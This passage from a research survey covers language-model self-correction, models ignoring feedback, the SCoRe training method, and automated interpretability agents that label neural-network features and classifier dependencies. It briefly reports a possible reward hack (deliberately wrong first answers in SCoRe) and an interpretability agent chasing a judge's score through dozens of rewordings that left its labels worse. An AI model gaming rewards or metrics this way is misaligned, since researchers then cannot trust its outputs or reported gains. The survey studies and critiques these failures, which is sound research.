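Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to train chat models. These are mostly polished answers that rarely show a writer correcting their own mistake. In five widely used datasets, the median example contains no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on", and 95% of examples contain at most one. In two datasets of text written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Reasoning texts are much longer, which exaggerates the contrast, but the gap is still very large.

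To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning text, nearly all of them on subjects other than maths. The blind spot shrank by 76%. On GSM8K items, the model's success rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% with errors in its own text, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% with errors in the user's message. A small part of the reduction therefore came from the model getting worse at correcting users.

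In a further experiment, Tsui recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the end of the error in both versions and averaged the difference for each model. Subtracting a multiple of this difference while Llama continued its own text raised its success rate on GSM8K items from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. So the model's internal record of whose turn it is affects whether it corrects an error. "Wait" hardly changed the activity in the direction of this difference, so it must work in some other way.

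### When the model knows it is wrong

Models can notice an error and still fail to correct it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) studies four fairly small open models and concludes that their main problem is failing to notice errors as they reason. But even when the error was located for them, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

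Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models much more help. A solver model answered a question, and if the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback on it. GPT-4.1 mini had the right answer, all the solver's earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. It was told to explain what had gone wrong without revealing the answer, and a filter removed the answer if it appeared anyway. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds, stopping once it answered correctly.

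The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. For each of nine tasks, the researchers estimated a target, the accuracy a solver would reach if it made full use of the feedback, allowing for feedback that was itself poor. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and the solvers then levelled off below the target. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, even the best were still 15 to 25 points short after ten rounds, or about five to eight problems. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, they were 3 to 8 points short.

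Even the small gap on GPQA is surprising, because each question has four options and a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. Given ten attempts, Llama-4-Maverick reached 96.5% with detailed feedback and about 86% when told only that its answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that solvers on multiple-choice questions often kept returning to the same one or two options, even though they had access to their earlier attempts and the feedback.

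A language model, o4-mini, sorted Claude's remaining errors by cause. It attributed between 63% and 100% of them, depending on the task, to Claude's failure to use good feedback, and human checkers agreed with 96% of its labels. This category doesn't distinguish a model that ignores advice from one that tries to follow it and can't. Inability seems likely in one arithmetic task, five-digit multiplication in base 16. No solver got more than 20% of these problems right after ten rounds, though both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication.

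Models may sometimes be right to resist feedback. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-4-Scout answers that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution. The feedback hints at another cereal without naming it, and the model repeats its answer. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Norman Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico, so the error may be in the answer key.

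The researchers tested several possible causes. Solvers resisted feedback no more on well-known subjects than on obscure ones, and the number of reasoning steps a question needed made little difference. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't explain the problem. Asking the solvers didn't reveal the cause either, because more than 95% of the time they answered that they understood the feedback, and they then often failed to use it.

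Confidence was the best predictor of whether a model would resist feedback. Jiang and colleagues measured it by sampling 50 answers to each question and checking how much they varied in meaning. Feedback fixed almost no errors when the answers hardly varied, but 40% to 80% when they varied a lot. In an earlier abstract, they had listed overconfidence among the causes they ruled out, but in the published version they report that confidence predicts resistance. The link may be partly circular, because the solver had already read the feedback when it produced the 50 answers. If nearly all of them were the same wrong answer, the feedback had already failed.

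Forcing the models to vary their answers raised accuracy, but it stayed below the target. The researchers had Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick generate 25 answers per round, threw out any that had already proved wrong, and picked one of the rest.

### Training a model to correct itself

An obvious way to teach a model to correct itself is to train it to imitate many examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Google's Gemini models in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* and found two problems.

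A model trained on example corrections learns to fix the errors in those examples, which may not be the errors it makes after training. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new answers. A model can also learn to leave its answers alone. After the researchers added examples in which a right answer stayed right, one model scored 55.0% both before and after review, without correcting any wrong answers or making any right answers wrong.

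Reinforcement learning deals with the first problem because the model practises on its own output. It writes an answer and a revision, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the model can still score well by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it. The method in the paper, called SCoRe, discourages this with two stages of training:

- In stage one, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't improve its score by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to revise.
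- In stage two, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fixing an error therefore earns an extra α, spoiling a right answer costs α, and repeating an answer earns no bonus.

The researchers recommend setting α above 1, so a wrong answer followed by a right one receives a larger total reward (1 + α) than two right answers (2). A model could in principle increase its reward by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. The results show no clear sign of this, since first-answer accuracy rose on MATH and fell by only about a point on HumanEval, the set of programming problems.

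The table gives accuracy before and after one review. The fix and break rates are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Training | Benchmark | First answer (%) | After review (%) | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | MATH | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| Imitating successful corrections | MATH | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| Imitating wrong–right pairs | MATH | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
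| SCoRe | MATH | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| None | HumanEval | 53.7 | 56.7 | 17.1 | 9.1 |
| Imitating wrong–right pairs | HumanEval | 56.1 | 54.3 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| SCoRe | HumanEval | 52.4 | 64.6 | 31.9 | 5.7 |

Kumar and colleagues report that the effect of self-correction on MATH accuracy improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. On HumanEval, by contrast, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

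Training the model only to get its first answer right did not teach it to review its answers. Its first answers on MATH were 61.8% correct, the highest of any version, but accuracy fell to 59.4% after review. SCoRe's training also requires a way to check whether each answer is right, such as an answer key for maths problems or tests for programs, and most explanations have neither.

### Does the blind spot persist in reasoning models?

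Reinforcement learning has since become the standard way to train models that reason at length, and these models often recheck their own steps. Their blind spot on Tsui's planted errors is usually small. Qwen3-32B can either reason at length or answer directly. Averaged over the three sets of items, it recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own text with reasoning switched off and 89.4% with it on. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, had a slightly negative blind spot on the GSM8K and PRM800K items, meaning it corrected its own text slightly more often than the user's. Its 8B counterpart still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

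These results come from planted errors, as do those of other tests of reasoning models. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the model's reasoning, and *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) alters a reasoning step that the model had got right. Such results may not apply to errors that models make themselves. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), models trained to correct errors planted in reasoning text learned to do so reliably, but they did not get much better at correcting their own, even on toy tasks. The same could be true of the Llama model that Tsui trained on reasoning text, since the 76% reduction was also measured on planted errors.

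Phi-4-reasoning-plus recovered from 70.7% of the errors Tsui planted, but in Zhang's experiment it fixed only about a quarter of its own errors on GSM8K. A likely reason is that a reasoning model catches many of its errors before it answers, so the ones that remain are the hardest for it to detect.

Extended reasoning did not solve the problem of unused feedback either. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking started at about 50% on AIME, ahead of the other solvers, but it also levelled off well below its target. According to o4-mini's labels, it had received adequate feedback on every AIME problem it still got wrong after ten rounds. Claude 3.7 dates from early 2025, and newer models may make better use of feedback.

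## Labels for features inside a language model

In the studies above, outside feedback usually came from an answer key or a program that checks solutions. No answer key exists for the parts of a neural network, but anyone with a copy of the network can test a part's label by running new text through the network and checking whether the label predicts how that part responds.

As a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers for each token. These numbers are its activations, and a neuron is a unit that produces one of them. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these things. It turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *f* in which almost every entry is zero, then uses *f* to rebuild the original. Training minimises

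‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

where *x̂* is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second keeps most of *f* at zero. Each entry of *f* is a feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), fewer than 60 features were active at once. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down while the model writes and watch how the text changes, a technique called steering.

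### GPT-4's labels for neurons

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read the 20 passages out of 50,000 that activated the neuron most and wrote a short label. GPT-4 then used the label to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of other passages. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10.

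The researchers also tried having GPT-4 revise its labels. GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples to a label, the researchers measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 revised the label using the results. OpenAI reported that this raised scores, but a higher score of this kind doesn't guarantee a more accurate label.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and read each label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the label describes and on nothing else. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences that fitted the label and searched a large body of text for other places where the neuron fired. The neurons fired on only 64% of the text that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the text they fired on fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a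 sentence about Wednesday but missed a Thursday and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

They attribute the high scores to sampling. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score came from ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. The label loses points only if "2001" turns up in one of the random five. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance that one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. So a label that is wrong about half of what it covers will almost always get a perfect score.

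A counterfactual test gave worse results. The model can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If some neurons encode the year, giving them the values they had for "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks of this kind, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, and far less than neurons chosen by measuring which words they fired on. Part of the problem is using individual neurons as the unit of explanation. Huang, Geiger and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so even a perfect label would have failed that test.

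### Where Delphi's labels fail

Sparse autoencoders offer better units to label but far more of them, so cost matters. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models and tools, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Its tool, Delphi, prompts a language model to describe the pattern in passages that activate a feature. It then uses an LLM judge to score the label in two main ways. In detection, the judge is given the label and a passage and predicts whether the feature activates anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the judge predicts whether the feature activates on highlighted tokens in the passage.

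Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They wanted labels that covered most of a feature's activations, were short, survived attempts to disprove them, had clear limits, and mentioned any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen labels (38%) failed.

| Failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
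| Describes input when the feature concerns output | 7 | Missed that the feature anticipates a word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | Took 89 words where 14 were enough |

With only 50 features, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. The types of failure also differ in seriousness. The three unclear labels were technically correct, and Delphi could have labeled the seven output features correctly only by luck, because it doesn't take into account which words a feature makes more likely.

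### An agent with four kinds of test

Parkhamchuk and Payne then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the tools a human researcher would use. It could look at strong, weak and absent activations, list the words a feature promotes, steer the model, score a draft label and save notes for later. The most useful tool let it test a hypothesis in four ways:

- In positive testing, the agent writes text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right.
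- In negative testing, it writes text that should not, such as the sentences about music videos when the hypothesis was "recorded evidence".
- In contrastive testing, it writes pairs of texts that differ only in the supposed trigger.
- In break testing, it looks for unusual cases that would prove the hypothesis wrong.

These tests corrected some errors. Delphi had labeled one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television.

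The average scores showed a different pattern. The researchers used 27 features to compare the agent with Delphi and with human interpretability experts, who could also test prompts and steer the model. The embedding score measures how close a label is to the activating passages in a numerical representation of meaning, without asking a judge to apply the label.

| Labels by | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Embedding (%) | Average (%) | Features won |
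|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 | 1 |

The agent and Delphi are effectively tied, with a gap of only 2.2 points across 27 features and 13 wins each. The experts' lower scores are less likely to be due to chance. They did almost as well as the others on the embedding score, and nearly all of their deficit came from the two scores in which a judge has to apply the label.

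### How a more exact label lost

One feature fires on the phrase "so far". Delphi's label for it was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human label was that the feature "activates on 'so' or 'thus' as part of 'so far' or 'thus far'", and also on "to" in "to date". That label scored 59%, not much better than guessing.

Every passage that contains "so far" fits both labels. If the judge applied them correctly, its predictions could differ only on passages that contain "thus far" or "to date" without "so far". Few such passages can have activated the feature, or Delphi's label would have missed them and scored lower. Both phrases are also too rare to appear in many ordinary passages that didn't activate it. So even if the experts were wrong about the extra phrases, their label should have lost only a few points. Most of the 38.5-point gap must have come from the judge,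 Claude Haiku 4.5, failing to apply a more complicated label.

A second feature supports the same conclusion. The experts' label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection. A label unrelated to the feature should score about 50%, the same as guessing, so this one did carry information, but the judge's predictions were the wrong way round. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label was accurate when they tested it by hand.

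The scores also penalised labels that describe a feature's effect on output. For the feature that anticipates a word related to applications, the experts' label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. In detection, the judge only has to identify which passages activate the feature, so a correct description of its effect on output is little help.

### Revising a good label into a worse one

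The agent could see these scores while it worked, and they influenced how it revised. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests on four hypotheses, then reworded its label 45 times trying to get a 2% gain, without running any more experiments. In several other runs, it found a correct label partway through but kept revising and finished with a worse one, even though it had experiments to guide its review.

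Parkhamchuk and Payne give two reasons. The first is that long runs used up to 350,000 tokens, and the agent lost track of early findings. Having it save its observations and reread them before writing the final label consistently helped. The second is that the scorer gave higher scores to labels like Delphi's, so the agent's labels came to resemble them as the researchers adjusted its instructions. The agent rarely used steering, the tool meant for output features, because the findings didn't improve its scores.

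The paper also cites the strong correlation between the agent's and Delphi's scores across features (0.81) as evidence that the two methods converged. But the scores could correlate even if the labels were quite different, since some features may be easier to label than others.

### A ceiling, poor features or a weak agent?

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores have a ceiling and that all three methods are close to it. They call the experts' low scores weak evidence for this. A ceiling could explain why the agent and Delphi tied, but not why the experts scored 14 to 16 points lower. The experts' low scores are better evidence that the scores don't measure what the researchers wanted from a label. This holds only if the experts' labels really are better, and the main reason to think so is that the experts wrote them to meet the researchers' five criteria.

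In the same study, a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept whichever scored highest beat both Delphi and the agent. This suggests that neither method had reached a limit, although some of the script's advantage may have been luck, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

The labels may fail because many features have no meaning that fits in a sentence. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted the 27 features by how much of their activation came from a single token. The best method averaged 91.6% on the five most concentrated features and 76.7% on the five least concentrated. Poor features could explain this gap, but so could a judge that handles one-word labels well and more complex ones badly. The scores may also be a poor guide to feature quality. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which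 features from randomised networks scored similarly to those from trained ones.

The agent also stuck with bad hypotheses instead of starting again, which a stronger model might not do. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten agent configurations on 20 tasks of this kind and found that success depended on informative counterexamples and careful reading of results, not on how much the agent explored. After 45 rewordings, the best next step is probably a different experiment. But a better agent judged by the same scores would still have a reason to write "so far" and leave out the rest.

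Fuzzing is also flawed, because a rule that ignores the label can pass the test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels. The software that built the tests highlighted an average of 1.9 tokens in passages where the feature fired and 3.6 where it didn't. A rule that only counted highlights averaged 96.9% accuracy across the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the LLM judges. The rule required the number of highlights in non-firing passages as an input, but a version without this information still scored 90.5%. Current versions of Delphi have a similar problem because they highlight one fixed position in every non-firing passage. A rule that checks only that position scores 97.8%.

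Chen found no sign that the judges were counting highlights, and the study doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong. Delphi and the agent may therefore still be tied. But fuzzing scores of 76.5% and 78.8% are little evidence of how good either set of labels is when a rule that ignores the label can score higher. Chen recommends reporting each score next to that of the best such rule, and checking that the score falls when the labels are shuffled.

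### Agents that report gains

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, presented at NeurIPS, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) address labels that are too broad. A random passage, such as a recipe, rarely tests a label like "video", because it fits neither "video" nor "recorded evidence". They look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Their labels have separate components, so that one label can cover several meanings, and their method explores a tree of revisions. They report that both changes improve the labels, and that the closer negatives expose biases in existing methods. Such negatives would rightly penalise "video", but they wouldn't help the longer "so far" label if the judge can't apply it.

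Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, use a similar idea in an agent called DAFI and let the feature itself decide. A language model writes prompts that fit the label and others that fall just outside it. If *A* is the share of the first group that activates the feature and *B* is the share of the second group that doesn't, the score is

2*AB*/(*A* + *B*)

which is high only when both shares are high. A label that is too broad lowers *A*. One that is too narrow lowers *B*, provided the model thinks of the right near misses: "thus far" would count against the label "so far" if it activated the feature. No judge has to apply the label to a passage, so this measure avoids most of what went wrong with the experts' labels.

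On 100 Gemma-2-2B features, revision raised DAFI's score from 82.1% to 91.4%. That is stronger evidence of improvement than a higher detection score, but the same measure was used to guide and grade the revisions, so some of the gain may come from keeping versions that happened to score well. DAFI also labels what a feature does to the output. Among features with reliable labels for both input and output, the two differed in meaning for 70.7%. In the paper's example, a feature fires on words about cats and promotes words like "cute". A label that covers only the input would miss this, as Delphi's did for seven of the 50 features.

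*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent's labels with Neuronpedia's one-shot labels on three models, using GPT-5 to write both. It scored the labels by writing new text from them and checking whether the feature fired, and by using them to predict activations on held-out text. Averaged over the 12 layers tested, the first score rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and the second from 0.64 to 0.71. The first score can't detect a label that is too narrow, because a label that names a single reliable trigger is enough to make the feature fire. Narrowing was sometimes correct, as when SAGE found that a feature labelled as negative contractions ignored "won't" and "don't" and fired on "can't". But the smaller gain in prediction suggests that the labels improved less overall than the first score implies. On DAFI's measure, SAGE's labels scored 78.3%, lower than DAFI's labels before any revision.

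Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe an agent called InterpAgent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. They had a model write a one-shot label for a feature and then revise it up to four times, testing each version on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't. They ranked all the versions on seven metrics and counted how often a revised one came first.

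| Model | Features | One-shot label first (%) | A revised label first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8 | 79.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7 | 83.3 |

They conclude that revision consistently beats the one-shot label. But after four revisions, four of the five competing labels are revisions, so a revised label would come first 80% of the time if the ranking were random. With Gemini and Claude, revised labels won at almost exactly that rate, and Claude's wins were spread nearly evenly over the five versions, from 16.7% to 23.3% each. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label won far more often than the 20% expected by chance, so it was better than a typical revision by these metrics. If some runs stopped early and produced fewer revisions, the 80% figure would be somewhat lower. Either way, a fair test would compare the one-shot label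 with a single revision chosen in advance.

The criticism of Delphi's scores also applies to the seven metrics. Four of them, including detection and a version of fuzzing, rely on a language model as a judge. This version of fuzzing highlights one or two random tokens in an activating passage and gives the label credit whenever the judge agrees that those tokens caused the activation. A precise label should usually lead the judge to disagree. Two other metrics use real activations, but both measure the same gap between prompts that should activate the feature and prompts that shouldn't.

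In one of InterpAgent's examples, revision did correct an error. The one-shot label for a feature was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but it missed that the text was in informal French. Prompts based on that label produced no gap in activation. The first revision added the French, and the gap rose to 2.24 standard deviations. The next three revisions changed the wording slightly but kept the same idea, and their gaps were 2.53, −0.72 and 1.39. Differences that large between labels that mean nearly the same thing must come mostly from the particular prompts the agent wrote.

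## An agent that tests its own account of an image classifier

An image classifier can recognise vases well on a standard test and still depend on the flowers in them. Explaining such a model means finding out which visual attributes raise or lower its scores. An agent can do this by making new images and seeing how the classifier scores them. A group at MIT has built a series of agents that run such experiments, and the latest tests its conclusion before reporting it.

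The series began with functions instead of images. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 functions whose workings they knew and gave them to an automated interpretability agent, which could choose inputs and see the outputs but not the code. The best version, running on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. On functions that respond to words about a particular subject, it succeeded 56% of the time. GPT-4 succeeded 89% of the time when it ran no experiments and only read ten ready-made examples, two of them relevant. The agent tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds to spiders. When it started from the same ready-made examples, it also succeeded 89% of the time, so experiments added nothing to the examples on these functions. On functions that encode facts, such as each country's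 capital, adding experiments to the examples raised success from 74% to 92%.

One numeric function in the paper drops from 9.7 to 0.7 at around *x* = 5.7. The agent measured it at every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at *x* = 5 and 1.23 at *x* = 7, but reported that the drop was between −6 and 0. In MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Tamar Rott Shaham, one of the researchers, suggests that the agents miss details because they sample too little where a function is irregular. In this case the agent had enough samples to locate the drop but didn't check its description against them.

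MAIA, described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), extended the approach to images. It gave GPT-4V, a model that reads images as well as text, tools for generating images, editing them and finding the real images that most activate a neuron. On artificial neurons with known behaviour, human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, a one-shot labelling system, 73% of the time. In another test, MAIA chose 22 neurons that responded to dog breeds and not to backgrounds. A classifier built on those neurons scored 83.7% on dogs with changed backgrounds. When GPT-4V chose the neurons from ready-made examples without experiments, the classifier scored 69.0%, about the same as with 22 neurons chosen at random.

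MAIA still needed human steering. Shaham and colleagues report that it showed confirmation bias and drew conclusions from small samples. Its image editor also made mistakes, such as leaving in an object it was supposed to remove.

### How SAIA checks a conclusion

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a check on the agent's conclusion. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and works as follows:

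1. The agent looks at images that the classifier scores highly and lists hypotheses about what raises the score, apart from the object itself.
2. It generates and edits images to test the hypotheses, for example by changing the colour of a suit, and continues until it reaches a conclusion.
3. A separate model instance reads the conclusion, but not the experiments behind it. It writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low, all of which include the object.
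4. An image generator produces the images, and the classifier scores them.
5. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, the run ends. If not, the agent gets the images and scores, along with ten real images that the classifier scores highly, and starts another round with new hypotheses.

In one run, the agent first concluded that a teddy-bear detector relied on educational settings. But some images that should have scored high under that explanation did not. Images of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, while educational settings without people scored only moderately. The agent therefore changed "educational settings" to "child interaction". Under the new explanation, a child hugging a bear in a park should score high and a bear in an empty classroom should not. The researchers' test set includes a teddy-bear detector built to favour young people. If this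 run used that detector, the revision brought the explanation closer to the truth, although the detector's rule doesn't require any interaction.

SAIA can run for up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. If no conclusion passes, it returns the one that best matched the classifier's behaviour. Ten rounds cost about $3, so a typical run costs roughly $1, far more than a one-shot label. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for labelling thousands of features but affordable for a handful.

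Unlike Self-Refine, SAIA gets external feedback from the classifier. The prompt for a new round also attributes the old conclusion to "a fellow scientist". This wording might reduce the blind spot that Tsui found for a model's own errors, but the experiments don't isolate its effect.

### Detectors with planted dependencies

To test SAIA against ground truth, Li and colleagues built 130 object detectors with 18 types of planted dependency, such as a bird detector that prefers beaches. Each one combines two existing models. One model looks for the object and gives a score *s*, and the other checks for the planted attribute. If the object is missing, the detector returns a random score between 0 and 0.1. If the object is there, the score is

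- *s* when the attribute is present
- (1 − α)*s* when the attribute is absent

where α sets the strength of the dependency. The paper describes α inconsistently and in one place says that the score is multiplied by α itself. The formula above comes from Li and colleagues' conference poster and fits their statement that a higher α means a stronger dependency. At α = 0.5, a missing attribute halves the score. At α = 0.9, it cuts a score of 0.8 to 0.08, which is as low as if the object weren't there.

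The main measure is a predictiveness score. For each description, the researchers generate ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, and count how many the detector scores as predicted. They compared SAIA with three alternatives:

- a one-shot description based on the highest-scoring images, in the style of MILAN
- a MAIA-style agent with the same model and tools as SAIA but no final check
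- ten such agents working independently, keeping the description with the highest predictiveness score

SAIA's average predictiveness rose over the rounds at both α = 0.5 and α = 0.9. It ended above all three alternatives and approached the score of the true descriptions.

Some of this rise would happen even if later conclusions were no better than earlier ones. If every conclusion had a 30% chance of passing the check, 30% of runs would have a passing conclusion after one round and 76% after four. The comparison with ten independent agents partly controls for this, because keeping the best of ten answers also benefits from repeated attempts. SAIA did better, usually with fewer attempts, so the results of its failed checks probably helped. But the independent agents weren't told which conclusions had failed, and that information alone might produce the gain. Detailed criticism added little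 in Stechly and colleagues' puzzles. Testing a version of SAIA that is told only that its conclusion failed would show how much the scored images add.

### Comparison with the planted truth

SAIA revises its description until it separates two groups of generated images, and the predictiveness score measures how well the description separates two such groups, so comparing the descriptions with the planted dependencies is a more independent test. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4 the true description of each detector, along with one description from SAIA and one from a competitor, and asked which of the two was closer in meaning to the true one. For strong dependencies (α = 0.9), GPT-4 chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the competitor. Its preference was weaker at α = 0.5.

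Random choices would favour SAIA 50% of the time. A rate of 60% would result if SAIA's description were clearly better for a fifth of the detectors and GPT-4 chose at random for the rest. It might do so because both descriptions were right, both were wrong, or it couldn't tell them apart. The comparison therefore suggests a modest advantage for SAIA but doesn't show how many of its explanations were true.

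In a smaller experiment, the researchers did count correct explanations. They built ten more detectors, each with two planted attributes. Five gave a full score only when both attributes were present. For example, one bench detector needed a wooden bench on a beach. The other five detectors needed only one attribute. The table shows how many detectors of each kind the agents explained correctly.

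| Rule | Agent | Found both attributes | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | MAIA | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Both needed | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Either enough | MAIA | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Either enough | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |

When the detector needed both attributes, SAIA found both in 80% of cases and MAIA in none. With only five detectors, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in 20% of cases and MAIA in none, but that difference comes from a single detector.

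SAIA's check works much better for the first kind of rule. Suppose the agent concludes that the bench detector gives wooden benches higher scores. If the detector gives high scores only to wooden benches on beaches, this conclusion is too broad. Most of the wooden benches in the test images won't be on beaches, so they will score low and the agent will have to try again.

If either attribute is enough, the same conclusion is too narrow, and the check will probably miss the error. All the wooden benches will score high, and benches made of other materials will score low unless they are on a beach. Even if one of the ten images meant to score low shows a beach, the conclusion still predicts 19 of the 20 scores correctly.

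Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that this weakness is common. In their example, a neuron fires on all pets, but the label "dog" gets a perfect score for precision because precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. They tested 18 measures by making labels much too narrow or much too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed both tests. One measure that failed was the difference between a neuron's average activation with and without the labelled concept. They class MAIA's evaluation as a variant of this measure. SAIA's stopping rule also compares two averages.

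Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did badly on the either-attribute detectors because it stopped after finding one attribute. That can explain only one of its four failures, because SAIA found neither attribute in the other three. For the bench detector, it settled on "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", perhaps because such benches are often wooden. Either-attribute rules also make single edits misleading. Changing a wooden bench on a beach to a metal one leaves the score high, which wrongly suggests that the wood doesn't matter.

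### Faulty images and prior beliefs

SAIA's experiments depend on the image generator producing what the agent asks for. The researchers tested what happens when it doesn't by replacing half of the agent's image prompts with empty text, which produced unrelated pictures. In 80% of the affected trials, the agent noticed and either changed its approach or ignored the bad images. Edits that change more than the agent intended, which MAIA's editor sometimes made, are harder to spot than unrelated pictures, and they may lead the agent to credit the wrong attribute for a change in score.

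The image generator is also biased. When asked for "a person wearing a tie", it almost always drew a man. If every picture shows a man, the agent can't tell that a tie detector scores men higher. The researchers varied the share of men in the pictures from 0% to 100% for one such detector. SAIA found the dependency every time but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men.

About 30 of the 130 detectors had dependencies that ran against stereotype, such as an apron detector that scored higher when men wore the aprons. SAIA's descriptions of these detectors were less predictive than its descriptions of stereotypical ones, though they also improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues think the priors of the model behind the agent probably limited its hypotheses. The separate instance that writes the test prompts may have similar priors and leave out the same possibilities. The classifier's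 scores don't depend on those priors, but they can correct the agent only on images that one of the two instances requests.

Within these limits, SAIA seems to have tried different ideas, whereas Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent kept rewording a label and gained nothing on average. On average, SAIA's hypotheses about a single detector were slightly less similar to one another than the true descriptions of all 130 detectors were.

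### Real classifiers and real photographs

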